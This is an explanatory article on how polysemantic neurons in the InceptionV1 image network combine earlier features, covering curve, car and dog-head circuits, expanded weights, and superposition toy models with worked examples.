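# How polysemantic neurons in vision networks combine features from earlier layers

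## Neurons, features and the meaning of polysemantic

An image-recognition network takes the pixels of a photograph and guesses what the photograph shows. It consists of layers of simple detectors, called neurons, and training sets the numbers that connect one layer to the next. Many neurons respond to something a person can name, such as an edge, a curve or a dog's snout. Others respond to several things with no obvious connection, and researchers call these polysemantic, after the linguists' term for a word with several meanings. The best-known example responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers have proposed three explanations of how earlier detectors combine into such a neuron, and understanding how the explanations differ requires knowing what a neuron computes.

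### What a neuron computes

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers at each, for red, green and blue. Giving every neuron its own weight for every pixel would take an impractical number of weights. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a section of an online textbook, calculates that a one-megapixel greyscale image would need 10<sup>12</sup> weights for a hidden grid of the same size. Two assumptions reduce that number. The first is that a whisker means the same thing wherever it appears in the image, so one set of weights can serve every position. The second is that a detector needs only a small neighbourhood of the image, so most of the weights can be dropped. A convolutional layer uses the remaining weights, a few hundred at most, as a small template that it slides across the whole grid to score each patch.

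Each template detects one pattern, so a layer applies many templates in parallel. Each one produces its own grid of scores, called a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes these channels together as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. Papers differ on which part of the cube they call a neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses the word only for a single cell, while later work usually uses it for the whole channel, which is more convenient because every cell in a channel applies the same template.

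The activation of neuron *o* at grid position (*i*, *j*) is

$$h_{o,i,j} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(u_o + \sum_{c}\sum_{a=-\Delta}^{\Delta}\sum_{b=-\Delta}^{\Delta} K_{o,c,a,b}\; x_{c,\,i+a,\,j+b}\Big)$$

Here *x* is the activations of the previous layer, *c* indexes that layer's channels, and *a* and *b* index positions in a small window, which is 3×3 cells when Δ is 1. Activity in a channel at a given position excites the neuron if the corresponding weight *K* is positive and inhibits it if *K* is negative. The bias *u* is a constant added to the total. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged.

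Because a neuron adds up its weighted inputs, different sets of inputs can push the total above zero. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have a weight of 0.8 from a whisker detector, a weight of 0.7 from a headlight detector, and a bias of −0.3. Whiskers at full strength (an input of 1) give 0.5, headlights at full strength give 0.4, and an image with neither gives −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0. An activation of 0.4 could therefore come from headlights or from slightly faint whiskers, and the activation alone isn't enough to tell which.

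The window covers only a few cells of the layer below, but each of those cells has its own window, so a neuron in the second of two stacked 3×3 layers already draws on 5×5 pixels. The region of the image that can affect a neuron at one position is its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives formulas for computing it.

### InceptionV1

The famous polysemantic neurons in vision belong to InceptionV1, which is circuit researchers' name for GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described the network in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014), and it set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet contest for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. It passes 224×224-pixel images through a few ordinary convolutional layers and then nine blocks, named mixed3a to mixed5b. A name such as 4e:55 means channel 55 of mixed4e.

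Each block runs four branches side by side on the same input and stacks their outputs into one layer. Three branches end in convolutions with windows of 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5. The fourth takes the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and then applies a 1×1 convolution. Wide windows need many weights. In mixed4e, the 5×5 branch would need about 1.7 million to produce its 128 channels directly from the 528 in the layer below. Instead, a 1×1 convolution first reduces the 528 channels to 32, and the two steps together need about 119,000 weights.

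This bottleneck makes connections harder to trace, because everything that 128 neurons draw from the layer below has to pass through 32 intermediate channels. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) note in *Visualizing Weights* that bottleneck channels are often polysemantic themselves. They usually multiply the two sets of weights together and read the connection from one wide layer to the next, which ignores the ReLU in between.

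The grid sizes and channel counts in the table come from Szegedy and colleagues. The descriptions follow the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which catalogues the neurons using feature visualisations. These are images optimised, starting from noise, to activate a chosen neuron strongly.

| Layer | Grid | Neurons | Typical responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 | simple local textures |
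| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 | more complex textures, still local |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 | complex patterns, some object parts such as dog eyes |
| mixed4b | 14×14 | 512 | billiard balls, trees against sky and ground |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 512 | wheels, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 | dog snouts, snake heads; the first neurons with several unrelated subjects |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 | particular species; several subjects at once, usually similar in appearance |
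| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 | candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | mostly collages with no clear subject |

Receptive fields grow quickly down this list. Based on the published window sizes, they are at most 59 pixels across in mixed3a and 91 in mixed3b. By mixed4b the maximum is 235 pixels, wider than the image, so from that layer on a neuron can in principle respond to anything in the photograph. The channel counts have little to do with how many things there are to detect. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes such choices in GoogLeNet as relatively arbitrary, since automatic tools for designing networks did not yet exist.

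According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, much early work settled on this network because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons that were still under investigation. Its size also helped, since a small group can go through the 5,488 neurons in its nine blocks more or less by hand. But a network chosen because its neurons looked meaningful may not be typical, so a property of this one 2014 design could be mistaken for a property of networks in general.

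### Features, directions and facets

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the introductory essay of the project that reverse-engineered InceptionV1. Its glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which gives one number for each image. In practice, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve. A circuit is a set of features in different layers, together with the weights that connect them.

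A feature can be represented by a single neuron or by a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, such as 0.6 times neuron A plus 0.8 times neuron B. A neuron is itself a direction, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. It differs from most other directions because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often look interpretable too, but less often than neurons do.

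A pure feature responds to a single property, while a multifaceted neuron responds to several different-looking things, which may well be related. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron detects dog heads whether they face left or right, and another, in mixed5a, responds to several kinds of ball. The *Zoom In* glossary treats polysemantic neurons as a special case of multifaceted neurons, in which the things they respond to are unrelated.

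Under the glossary's definition, a neuron is polysemantic only if the things it responds to really are unrelated, so applying the label means claiming that they have nothing in common. Cammarata, in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, uses a looser definition that covers any neuron that *appears* to have several unrelated jobs. The looser definition is more useful because whether the cases are related is exactly what is in dispute. For example, some mixed4e neurons respond to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which have unrelated functions but nearly the same outline.

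### Three accounts

Olah and colleagues argued that the network has already separated the different things a polysemantic neuron responds to in earlier layers, and that the neuron then combines them. This can be called the mixing account. Their evidence was a car detector in layer mixed4c whose output goes to neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons, and concluded that polysemantic neurons are in some sense deliberate.

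They contrasted this with the intertwined-detection account, which they thought the car circuit ruled out. On that account, detecting cars and detecting dogs are "deeply intertwined" because the same upstream neurons detect both, so the network never forms a car feature that doesn't also respond to dogs.

On the shared-property account, the neuron detects a single property that is present in all the images it responds to and that observers missed. Olah and colleagues explicitly denied that this was true of the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata, a co-author of that denial, now believes the neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

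The accounts imply different wiring into the neuron. If the network mixes features that were already separate, then some earlier layer contains a feature active on cats but not cars and another active on cars but not cats, and both connect to the neuron with positive weights. Silencing the car feature should eliminate the response to cars without changing the response to cats. On the other two accounts, the same upstream neurons carry both responses, and silencing any of them should weaken both.

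Detectors throughout the network draw on the same edges and curves in the first layers, so everything is intertwined if one looks far enough upstream. The intertwined-detection account therefore has to claim that no layer before the neuron separates the two things. That is hard to establish, and a single pure car detector with a strong weight into the neuron would be strong evidence against it.

Wiring that combines separate features also doesn't show that those features are unrelated. The dog-head neuron responds to heads facing either way because it combines two pathways, one for each direction, which inhibit each other over several layers before a final neuron responds to either. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". If the pathways detected cats and cars instead, the same wiring diagram would describe a polysemantic neuron.

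New images are the better test of a shared property. If the neuron detects a V, it should respond to a V drawn on a plain background and to other V-shaped objects of the right size, but not to a cat photographed so that no V is visible. If the mixing account is right, the neuron should respond little to a bare V and well to any cat with the usual whiskers and eyes. A picture with both a cat and a car inside the neuron's window should also give a total before ReLU close to the sum of their separate contributions.

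Intertwined detection makes a vaguer prediction, which is that the neuron should respond to whatever activates the shared machinery. This might include odd images that are neither cat nor car and that no single description covers. The distinction from the shared-property account is not sharp, since any machinery computes *some* function of the image and one could always call that function a property. The *Zoom In* glossary requires a meaningful feature to respond to an "articulable" property, and this seems the right requirement. Someone who proposes a shared property should be able to state it in advance and use it to predict the neuron's responses.

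How later layers use a neuron's output is a third kind of evidence. Olah and colleagues had already relied on it for curve detectors, which feed later detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as one would expect. By the same reasoning, a V detector should feed neurons for V-shaped things in general, and later layers would not need to separate the different things it responds to.

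Mixing by superposition requires a readout, a downstream computation that combines the neuron with others to recover the cat feature without the car feature. Cammarata's objection to the car-and-dog circuit is that it lacks such a readout, since "nothing reads that combination." If detection is intertwined, later layers still have to tell cats from cars, because the network's 1,000 classes distinguish them. But those layers would be separating the two for the first time, so earlier layers should not contain a cleaner version of either feature.

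A neuron that mixes features need not group them arbitrarily. On the superposition view, Cammarata writes, a network could have packed its features together in many almost equally good ways, so the particular grouping carries almost no information. If so, a retrained network would probably pair cats with something else. Cammarata's alternative, recursive generalization, is that a neuron starts with one concept and extends to adjacent ones during training. In a language model, for example, a neuron for the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence. A vision neuron that developed this way might have separate inputs for each of its cases, as the mixing account predicts, and still have a good reason for grouping them.

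### What polysemantic neurons do to the weights

Circuits research tries to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. Voss and colleagues compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the first step is to name the values in the registers. Once the neurons have names, a positive weight from a wheel detector to the lower part of a car detector's window clearly means that wheels at the bottom count as evidence for a car.

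Polysemantic neurons undermine this. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the link amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. But only one weight joins the two neurons (or, in a convolution, one small grid of weights). Training may have made that weight positive because of just one of the 25 pairings, and nobody can tell which from its value alone. A chain of three such neurons has 125 possible readings.

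How serious this problem is depends on which account is right. If neurons mix separate features, the 25 connections are real, and it makes sense to split each neuron into pure features and give every pair its own weight. Olah and colleagues hoped for something like this, which they called "unfolding" the network. If detection is intertwined, researchers can still sort a neuron's responses into cats and cars, but both groups will trace back to the same inputs, so the sorting explains little about how the neuron works. If both neurons detect a shared property, the five apparent meanings at each end are one meaning, and the weight has a single interpretation that nobody had found.

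Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that much of the field turned to learned sets of features because researchers considered neurons too complex and polysemantic to study directly. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Their paper is about language models, but this view of neurons owed much to two examples in InceptionV1, the cat-and-car neuron and the car detector that feeds dog neurons.

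## How a neuron assembles a detector from the layer below

The disputes over both examples are about how neurons are connected, and researchers learned to interpret such connections by studying less disputed neurons. A curve detector, a car detector and a dog-head detector illustrate most of what a few layers of weights can do. Each combines several inputs without being polysemantic, so they are a useful baseline for the disputed cases.

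### Reading a grid of weights

The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, with two axes for relative position in the window, one for the input channel and one for the output channel. Picking one neuron in each layer leaves a two-dimensional grid of weights, 5×5 for a 5×5 convolution, which a person can view as a small picture. A positive weight in the top left corner means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires above and to the left of the later one's position.

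A neuron can detect a feature mainly through inhibition. Some neurons in mixed3a detect the absence of colour, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* that almost all of these neurons' large weights are negative and come from colour detectors. Any strong colour in the window therefore silences them.

A neuron in these layers has hundreds of input grids, and people usually look only at the strongest. The overview ranks grids by their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and lets readers browse the top 50 inputs to any neuron. *Visualizing Weights* says that nobody knows how much of a neuron's behavior depends on the many small weights left out, and that polysemantic neurons suggest it could be a lot. If a neuron's second meaning came from a hundred small weights instead of one large one, looking only at the strongest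 inputs would probably miss it.

A weight's influence also depends on how active its input neuron is. A large weight from a neuron that rarely fires makes little difference on most images. Attribution accounts for this by multiplying each weight by the input neuron's activation on a particular image. For example, a headlight detector that fires at 0.5 and has a weight of 0.7 contributes 0.35. If only a weighted sum separates the two layers, these contributions and the bias add up exactly to the neuron's total before ReLU.

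### Multiplying out the bottleneck

In the 3×3 and 5×5 branches of InceptionV1, the 1×1 bottleneck does separate the two layers, so no single stored weight connects a neuron in one block to a neuron in the next. Researchers calculate one by adding up the paths through the bottleneck:

$$W_{o,c,a,b} = \sum_{m} K_{o,m,a,b}\; B_{m,c}$$

Here *B* is the 1×1 weight from input neuron *c* to bottleneck channel *m*, and *K* is the weight from that channel to output neuron *o* at window position (*a*, *b*). A path counts towards excitation if its two weights have the same sign and towards inhibition if they have opposite signs. Circuit researchers call the results expanded weights. For the pooling branch, they repeat the 1×1 weight at every position in the pooling region.

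Expanded weights are not fully independent of each other. In the 5×5 branch of mixed4e, each window position has 67,584 expanded weights, all of which come from the same 32 bottleneck channels. Training can't adjust one weight without changing others, so some of the smaller ones may be by-products of changes to others.

The formula also leaves out the ReLU after the bottleneck. When a bottleneck channel's total is negative, every path through that channel carries nothing, whatever the product of the weights. A small example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that one intermediate neuron computes *x* − *y*, another computes *y* − *x*, and the output neuron adds the two with weights of 1. With ReLU in place, only one of the intermediate neurons can be active at a time, and the output is

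$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x) = |x-y|$$

The output neuron fires whenever *x* and *y* differ, but its expanded weights from both inputs are zero (1 − 1 for *x* and −1 + 1 for *y*). Someone who read only the expanded weights would wrongly conclude that neither input matters.

*Visualizing Weights* describes a real case of this in boundary detectors such as 3b:345. One of their main inputs is a family of mixed3a neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, a pattern common where an object in focus meets a blurred background. A boundary detector responds to the fine texture on either side. A fine-texture neuron two layers back therefore excites it in one arrangement and inhibits it in the other, and the two effects cancel in the expanded weights. The article suggests calculating the strongest excitation that one neuron could cause in the other,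 measuring the effect on a particular image, or sorting the effects over many images into their main cases.

This matters for polysemantic neurons because the ReLU separates a neuron's alternative cases. Expanded weights are fairly reliable for a neuron that needs all its inputs together, and least reliable for one that any of several inputs can activate. The risk of misreading them is greatest when the weights span several layers, as with the boundary detectors, but a single bottleneck ReLU could cause the same problem.

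### Curve detectors

The most thoroughly studied neurons in the network are ten curve detectors in mixed3b, which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months examining for *Curve Detectors* (2020). Each responds to curves in a preferred orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels, though it tolerates a wide range of radii, and is largely unaffected by colour, brightness and texture. One of them, 3b:379, fires in only 11% of cases. Its totals are most negative for curves more than 45 degrees from its preferred orientation.

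The circuit builds up to curve detectors gradually. The first convolutional layer contains mostly colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which detect an edge at a particular angle. The next layer has edge detectors that tolerate small shifts in position and don't depend on which side is dark. The third has detectors for longer lines and tiny curves, and mixed3a has early curve detectors that resemble the final ones.

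The last step, from mixed3a to mixed3b, is the easiest to understand. In the 5×5 grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. Olah and colleagues interpret this as detecting tangent curves, where a smaller piece of curve excites the later neuron if it runs in the right direction for its position along the larger arc. Several such pieces together produce a strong response.

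A curve detector that adds up pieces in this way should respond somewhat to incomplete curves, and experiments with drawn shapes confirm this. An angle made of two straight lines activates the detector weakly when either line matches the tangent at some point on the preferred arc. The response is strongest when both lines fit the arc about as closely as they can, and rounding off the corner increases it further. The same weights that detect the curve produce these weak responses to angles, so the responses are not a second meaning.

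Early curve detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. This probably explains why the detectors in mixed3b lack what *Curve Detectors* calls echoes, the weak responses that detectors in mixed3a have to curves facing the opposite way. Suppose a curve facing the wrong way activates the early detector for that direction at 1 and produces an echo of 0.2 in the early detector for the opposite direction. With weights of −1 and +1, the later neuron receives a total of −0.8, so the echo does not activate it.

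The other nine detectors work in nearly the same way, with the weights turned. Rotating both the early curve and the later curve by the same angle *φ* rotates the grid between them too:

$$W_{\theta'+\varphi\,\to\,\theta+\varphi}(R_\varphi\, d) \approx W_{\theta'\to\theta}(d)$$

In this equation, *θ*′ and *θ* are the orientations of the early and later detectors, *d* is the displacement between them, and *R<sub>φ</sub>* rotates that displacement by *φ*. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call this an equivariant circuit and illustrate it with four detectors chosen for their clean weights and even spacing. The full set is less regular and has gaps at some orientations. Neurons that respond to two curve directions partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for more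 curve features.

One way to test an explanation of a circuit is to rebuild the circuit from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial version by hand and compared its curve detectors with the originals on drawn curves. The responses were similar across a range of radii and orientations. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes the method as a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, so the similarity is strong evidence that the tangent-curve algorithm is enough to detect curves. However, the copy was less tolerant of varied colours and textures than the original, and a test on drawn curves alone could not show whether the original neurons also detect something unrelated.

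The evidence against a second meaning comes mostly from photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly 3b:379 had responded to them. Almost all the strong activations were responses to curves. When each activation was weighted by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output. *Curve Detectors* puts the rest down to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images. Attribution images, which show the parts of a photograph that drove the neuron, make this explanation more plausible, because they revealed faint curves in many of the photographs that Cammarata had labelled as having none. Without them, it would be a generous reading of the other 45%.

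Curve detectors respond slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, an effect known as combing. This preference may be useful, since wheels have spokes and clock faces have markings, or it may be a side effect of a convenient way to build curve detectors. The article does not clearly favour any explanation. If combing is a side effect, it is a small example of intertwined detection, since the neuron responds to the extra lines because the machinery for detecting curves also responds to them.

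InceptionV1 does not seem to be the only network that builds complex detectors from simpler ones. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a curve feature in a vision transformer, which works very differently from a convolutional network. In that model, colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, line detectors combine into a simple curve detector, and lines and simple curves combine into a more complex curve detector. This supports generalizing about early vision, where the features are simple and any image network is likely to need them. It is weaker evidence about layers such as mixed4e, where the polysemantic neurons are.

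### The car detector

A car detector has to combine parts that look very different. The car detector in mixed4c has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its convolutional kernel and from wheel detectors in the lower part. *Visualizing Weights* shows this by synthesising an image to match all the input weights at each position, which produces a grid of small pictures with car windows above wheels.

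A toy version needs only two inputs, a window at the top and a wheel at the bottom. Each has a weight of 1, and the neuron has a bias of −1.5. A window or a wheel alone brings the total to −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. Both together bring it to 0.5, so the neuron fires. The last column of the table gives the output of a neuron with the same weights but a bias of −0.5.

| Window at top | Wheel at bottom | Output with bias −1.5 | Output with bias −0.5 |
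|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With a bias of −1.5, the neuron computes a logical AND, so it responds only to the window and the wheel together, as parts of one thing. With a bias of −0.5, it computes an OR, so either input is enough, and the images that activate it would include some with only windows and some with only wheels. The positive weights are the same in both cases, so a diagram that leaves out the bias doesn't show whether a neuron requires several parts or responds to any one of several alternatives.

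The total depends on the position of each feature as well as on the bias. In the toy version, the wheel weight is zero in the upper half of the window, so a wheel there adds nothing. An upside-down car, with its wheels at the top and its windows at the bottom, therefore leaves the total at −1.5.

Real neurons don't behave exactly like a truth table. Activations have no upper limit, so a window detector with an activation of 2 would produce an output of 0.5 even with no wheel present. The actual car detector also has many more than two inputs, and each can be partly active. It is better described as adding up evidence for a car, with a threshold high enough that one kind of evidence is usually not enough. A weak response to a lone wheel would then be like a curve detector's weak response to an angle.

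The grid of small pictures shows only one image for each position, which works when a neuron has a single kind of input there. *Visualizing Weights* warns that the grid can't represent a position that responds to several very different things, as happens in multifaceted and polysemantic neurons. The mixed4c car detector is clean enough for the method to work, which is partly why researchers were surprised that its output goes to neurons that mainly detect dogs.

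### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and many of InceptionV1's neurons are devoted to detecting them. Its earlier layers distinguish dog heads facing left from those facing right, and a later neuron responds to both. A simpler dog-head neuron could have detected both poses with one set of inputs, by accepting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

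Olah and colleagues found that the network keeps the left-facing and right-facing pathways separate for three layers before a fourth combines them. Each pathway has its own series of detectors, including some for a head together with a neck. The weights from head detectors to these head-and-neck detectors are positive only on the side of the neck where the head should be.

The inhibition between the pathways sharpens the contrast at each step. Let *L* and *R* be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one position. In a toy version with weights of 1 and −1, the next pair of neurons computes

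$$L' = \mathrm{ReLU}(L-R), \qquad R' = \mathrm{ReLU}(R-L)$$

An ambiguous image with *L* = 0.9 and *R* = 0.3 gives *L*′ = 0.6 and *R*′ = 0, so only the pathway for left-facing heads remains active. A final neuron with a weight of 1 from each pathway and no bias then fires at 0.6, as it would for the mirror image.

If both inputs are equally strong, they cancel each other and the final neuron stays at zero, as in an exclusive OR. Olah and colleagues observed that the real circuit behaves somewhat like this. It is not a pure exclusive OR, because eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later head detectors more directly.

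The final neuron in the toy version computes |*L* − *R*|, the function for which the expanded weights were misleading earlier. Multiplying the weights across both layers would suggest that evidence for a left-facing or right-facing head has no effect on the neuron. Finding this kind of union requires following it one layer at a time.

The union step also depends on position. According to Olah and colleagues, the positive weights from the two pathways extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts of left-facing and right-facing dogs end up at the same point. The article on equivariance adds that the weights from one pathway are approximately a mirror image of those from the other.

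Olah's slides report that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is good evidence that the network depends on a separate pathway for that pose. It is less direct than measuring the final dog-head neuron, because the removed detector may also influence the classification by other routes.

### When a union becomes polysemantic

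The dog-head neuron has two facets with separate inputs, but it isn't polysemantic, because "a dog's head, facing either way" is a single property. The wiring gives some support to that description, because mirroring an image swaps the roles of the two pathways, as expected if both detect the same kind of object in different poses.

If the input for right-facing heads were replaced with an input for the fronts of cars, the neuron would become polysemantic, but its own weights and bias would stay the same. An investigator therefore could not tell the difference from the weights and bias alone, and would have to know what the upstream neurons detect and then decide whether those things are related.

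The two pathways would no longer mirror each other, but that wouldn't rule out a sensible union, since many sensible unions lack this symmetry. Boundary detectors, for example, combine several cues, including changes in texture and changes in colour. No rotation or reflection turns one of these cues into the other, but they belong together because both tend to occur at the edge of an object.

Separate wiring is not a reliable test either. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) examined a neuron in AlexNet, an earlier image-recognition network, that appears to detect concentric circles. Pruning removes the weights a neuron doesn't need for a chosen set of images, leaving a smaller circuit that preserves its response to them. Pruning for arcs at different rotations left circuits with distinct weights, while arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared a circuit. A circle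 contains arcs at every rotation, so a detector for a single shape can consist of several separable circuits.

If researchers have correctly identified the upstream neurons, the weights and biases can show that the cases a neuron responds to have separate inputs and that either case can activate it alone. They can't show that the cases have nothing in common, because researchers may have overlooked something the cases share.

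In tests with simple curves, neuron 4a:406 in InceptionV1 seems to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds, for no obvious reason, to curves at two other angles. *Curve Detectors* found an explanation in the photographs that activate the neuron, which contain the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The neuron makes more sense as a detector for a circle tilted in three dimensions.

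## How unrelated features can share neurons and be recovered

A layer can use the tilted-circle detector without distinguishing cups from pans. But the network eventually has to distinguish dogs from cars, and it can't do that using only the activation of a neuron that responds to both. On the superposition view, later layers recover the dog feature, for example, by combining several neurons that each respond to dogs and to something else.

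### Three features in two neurons

Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, A and B, while the layer before it has separate detectors for a car and for the faces of two breeds of dog. Each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and the neurons add them up as follows:

$$A = \text{dog}_1 + \text{car}, \qquad B = \text{dog}_2 + \text{car}$$

Both neurons are polysemantic, but a later layer can recover all three features with these readouts:

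$$\text{dog}_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A-B), \quad \text{dog}_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(B-A), \quad \text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1)$$

| Present in the image | A | B | dog<sub>1</sub> readout | dog<sub>2</sub> readout | car readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog<sub>1</sub> and dog<sub>2</sub> | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
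| dog<sub>1</sub> and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The readouts are correct whenever only one feature is present. When both dogs are present, A and B have the same values as when a car is present, so the later layer detects a car and no dogs. No readout of A and B could distinguish these two cases.

This matters more the more often the two dogs appear together. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, both dogs are present 0.01% of the time, and only about one in a hundred car readings is false.

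The car readout also relies on features being exactly 0 or 1. If the first dog had a strength of 2, A would be 2 and the car readout would be 1, even though the image contains no car. A later layer could avoid this by subtracting the dog<sub>1</sub> readout from A, which leaves the smaller of A and B. This works for a dog or a car of any strength, and for a car together with one dog, but two dogs still produce a positive car readout.

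### Nearly orthogonal directions

In the plane of A and B, the first dog lies along A, the second along B, and the car along the diagonal between them. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they overlap. It is 0 for directions at right angles (orthogonal) and 1 for identical ones. The car's cosine with each dog is 0.71, which is a lot of overlap, but some overlap is unavoidable because three directions in a plane can't all be orthogonal to each other.

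Larger layers have room for many more features. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with *n* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022).

ReLU limits how a layer can use that room, because activations after ReLU can't be negative. If each feature adds a fixed pattern to the activations, two features are nearly orthogonal only when they share few neurons. The 528 neurons of mixed4d still allow more than 10,000 groups of five, with no two groups sharing more than one neuron. Suppose each feature raises the five neurons in its own group by 1, and its readout averages those five. The feature then adds 1 to its readout, and any other feature adds at most 0.2.

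That 0.2 is interference. A bias of −0.2 removes it but also lowers the correct reading to 0.8. If five other features are present and each raises a different neuron in the group, however, the readout detects a feature that isn't there. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines features as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover each of them to within a stated tolerance. Features that share neurons but can't be separated don't meet this definition.

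### The toy models

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements, so they trained very small networks on artificial data in which they knew all the features. Their basic model compresses *n* feature values, *x*, into a smaller number *m* of hidden values, *h*, and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column *W<sub>i</sub>* of the matrix *W* is the direction that represents feature *i*. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance *I<sub>i</sub>* for each feature:

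$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

With five features and two hidden values, the model kept more features when they were sparser. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never kept more features than it had hidden values, however sparse the features were.

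ReLU lets the two features in an opposite pair share a single hidden value, *h* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, and be recovered as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). If only the first feature is present, the second readout receives a negative number, which ReLU turns into 0, so the interference causes no error. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for features that are 0 or 1 and present with probability *p*. Sharing the hidden value gives an error of 2*p*<sup>2</sup>, from the cases where both features are present, while storing one feature and reading the other as absent gives an error of *p*. Sharing is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

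Which features share a direction depends partly on the data. In the toy models, features that tended to occur together got orthogonal directions when there was room, while features that rarely occurred together were more likely to interfere. Elhage and colleagues concluded that different networks may well group the same features. This weakens Cammarata's argument that superposition makes the grouping in a polysemantic neuron nearly arbitrary, but does not refute it. Cats rarely appear in photographs with cars, pianos or volcanoes, so a tendency to separate features that occur together would not explain why a network paired cats with cars in particular.

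In the basic model, features are not tied to individual hidden neurons. Multiplying *W* by any rotation *O* leaves the outputs unchanged, because (*OW*)<sup>T</sup>(*OW*) = *W*<sup>T</sup>*W*. Applying ReLU to the hidden layer as well removes this freedom, since ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues trained models with this added ReLU, using ten features and five neurons. For each setting they showed, they trained 1,000 models and kept the one with the lowest loss. When the features were dense, most neurons represented a single feature, and as sparsity increased, more neurons became polysemantic. Some models contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, as InceptionV1 does. This comparison is loose, though, because the hidden ReLU does nothing useful in this model, and training bypasses it where possible.

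### Storing features and computing with them

So far the toy models only store features and return them. Layers in a real network also have to compute new ones. To study this, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

This method can compute the absolute values of 20 features with 40 neurons. The network had 40 neurons and 100 features, and when the features were sparse enough, it computed absolute values for more than 20 of them by sharing neurons. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons still represented a single feature, while a few became highly polysemantic.

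Many of the shared neurons had a large weight from one feature and small weights from others. Nearly all the images that activate such a neuron most strongly would contain its main feature, so someone who looked only at those images would probably conclude that the neuron responds to that feature alone.

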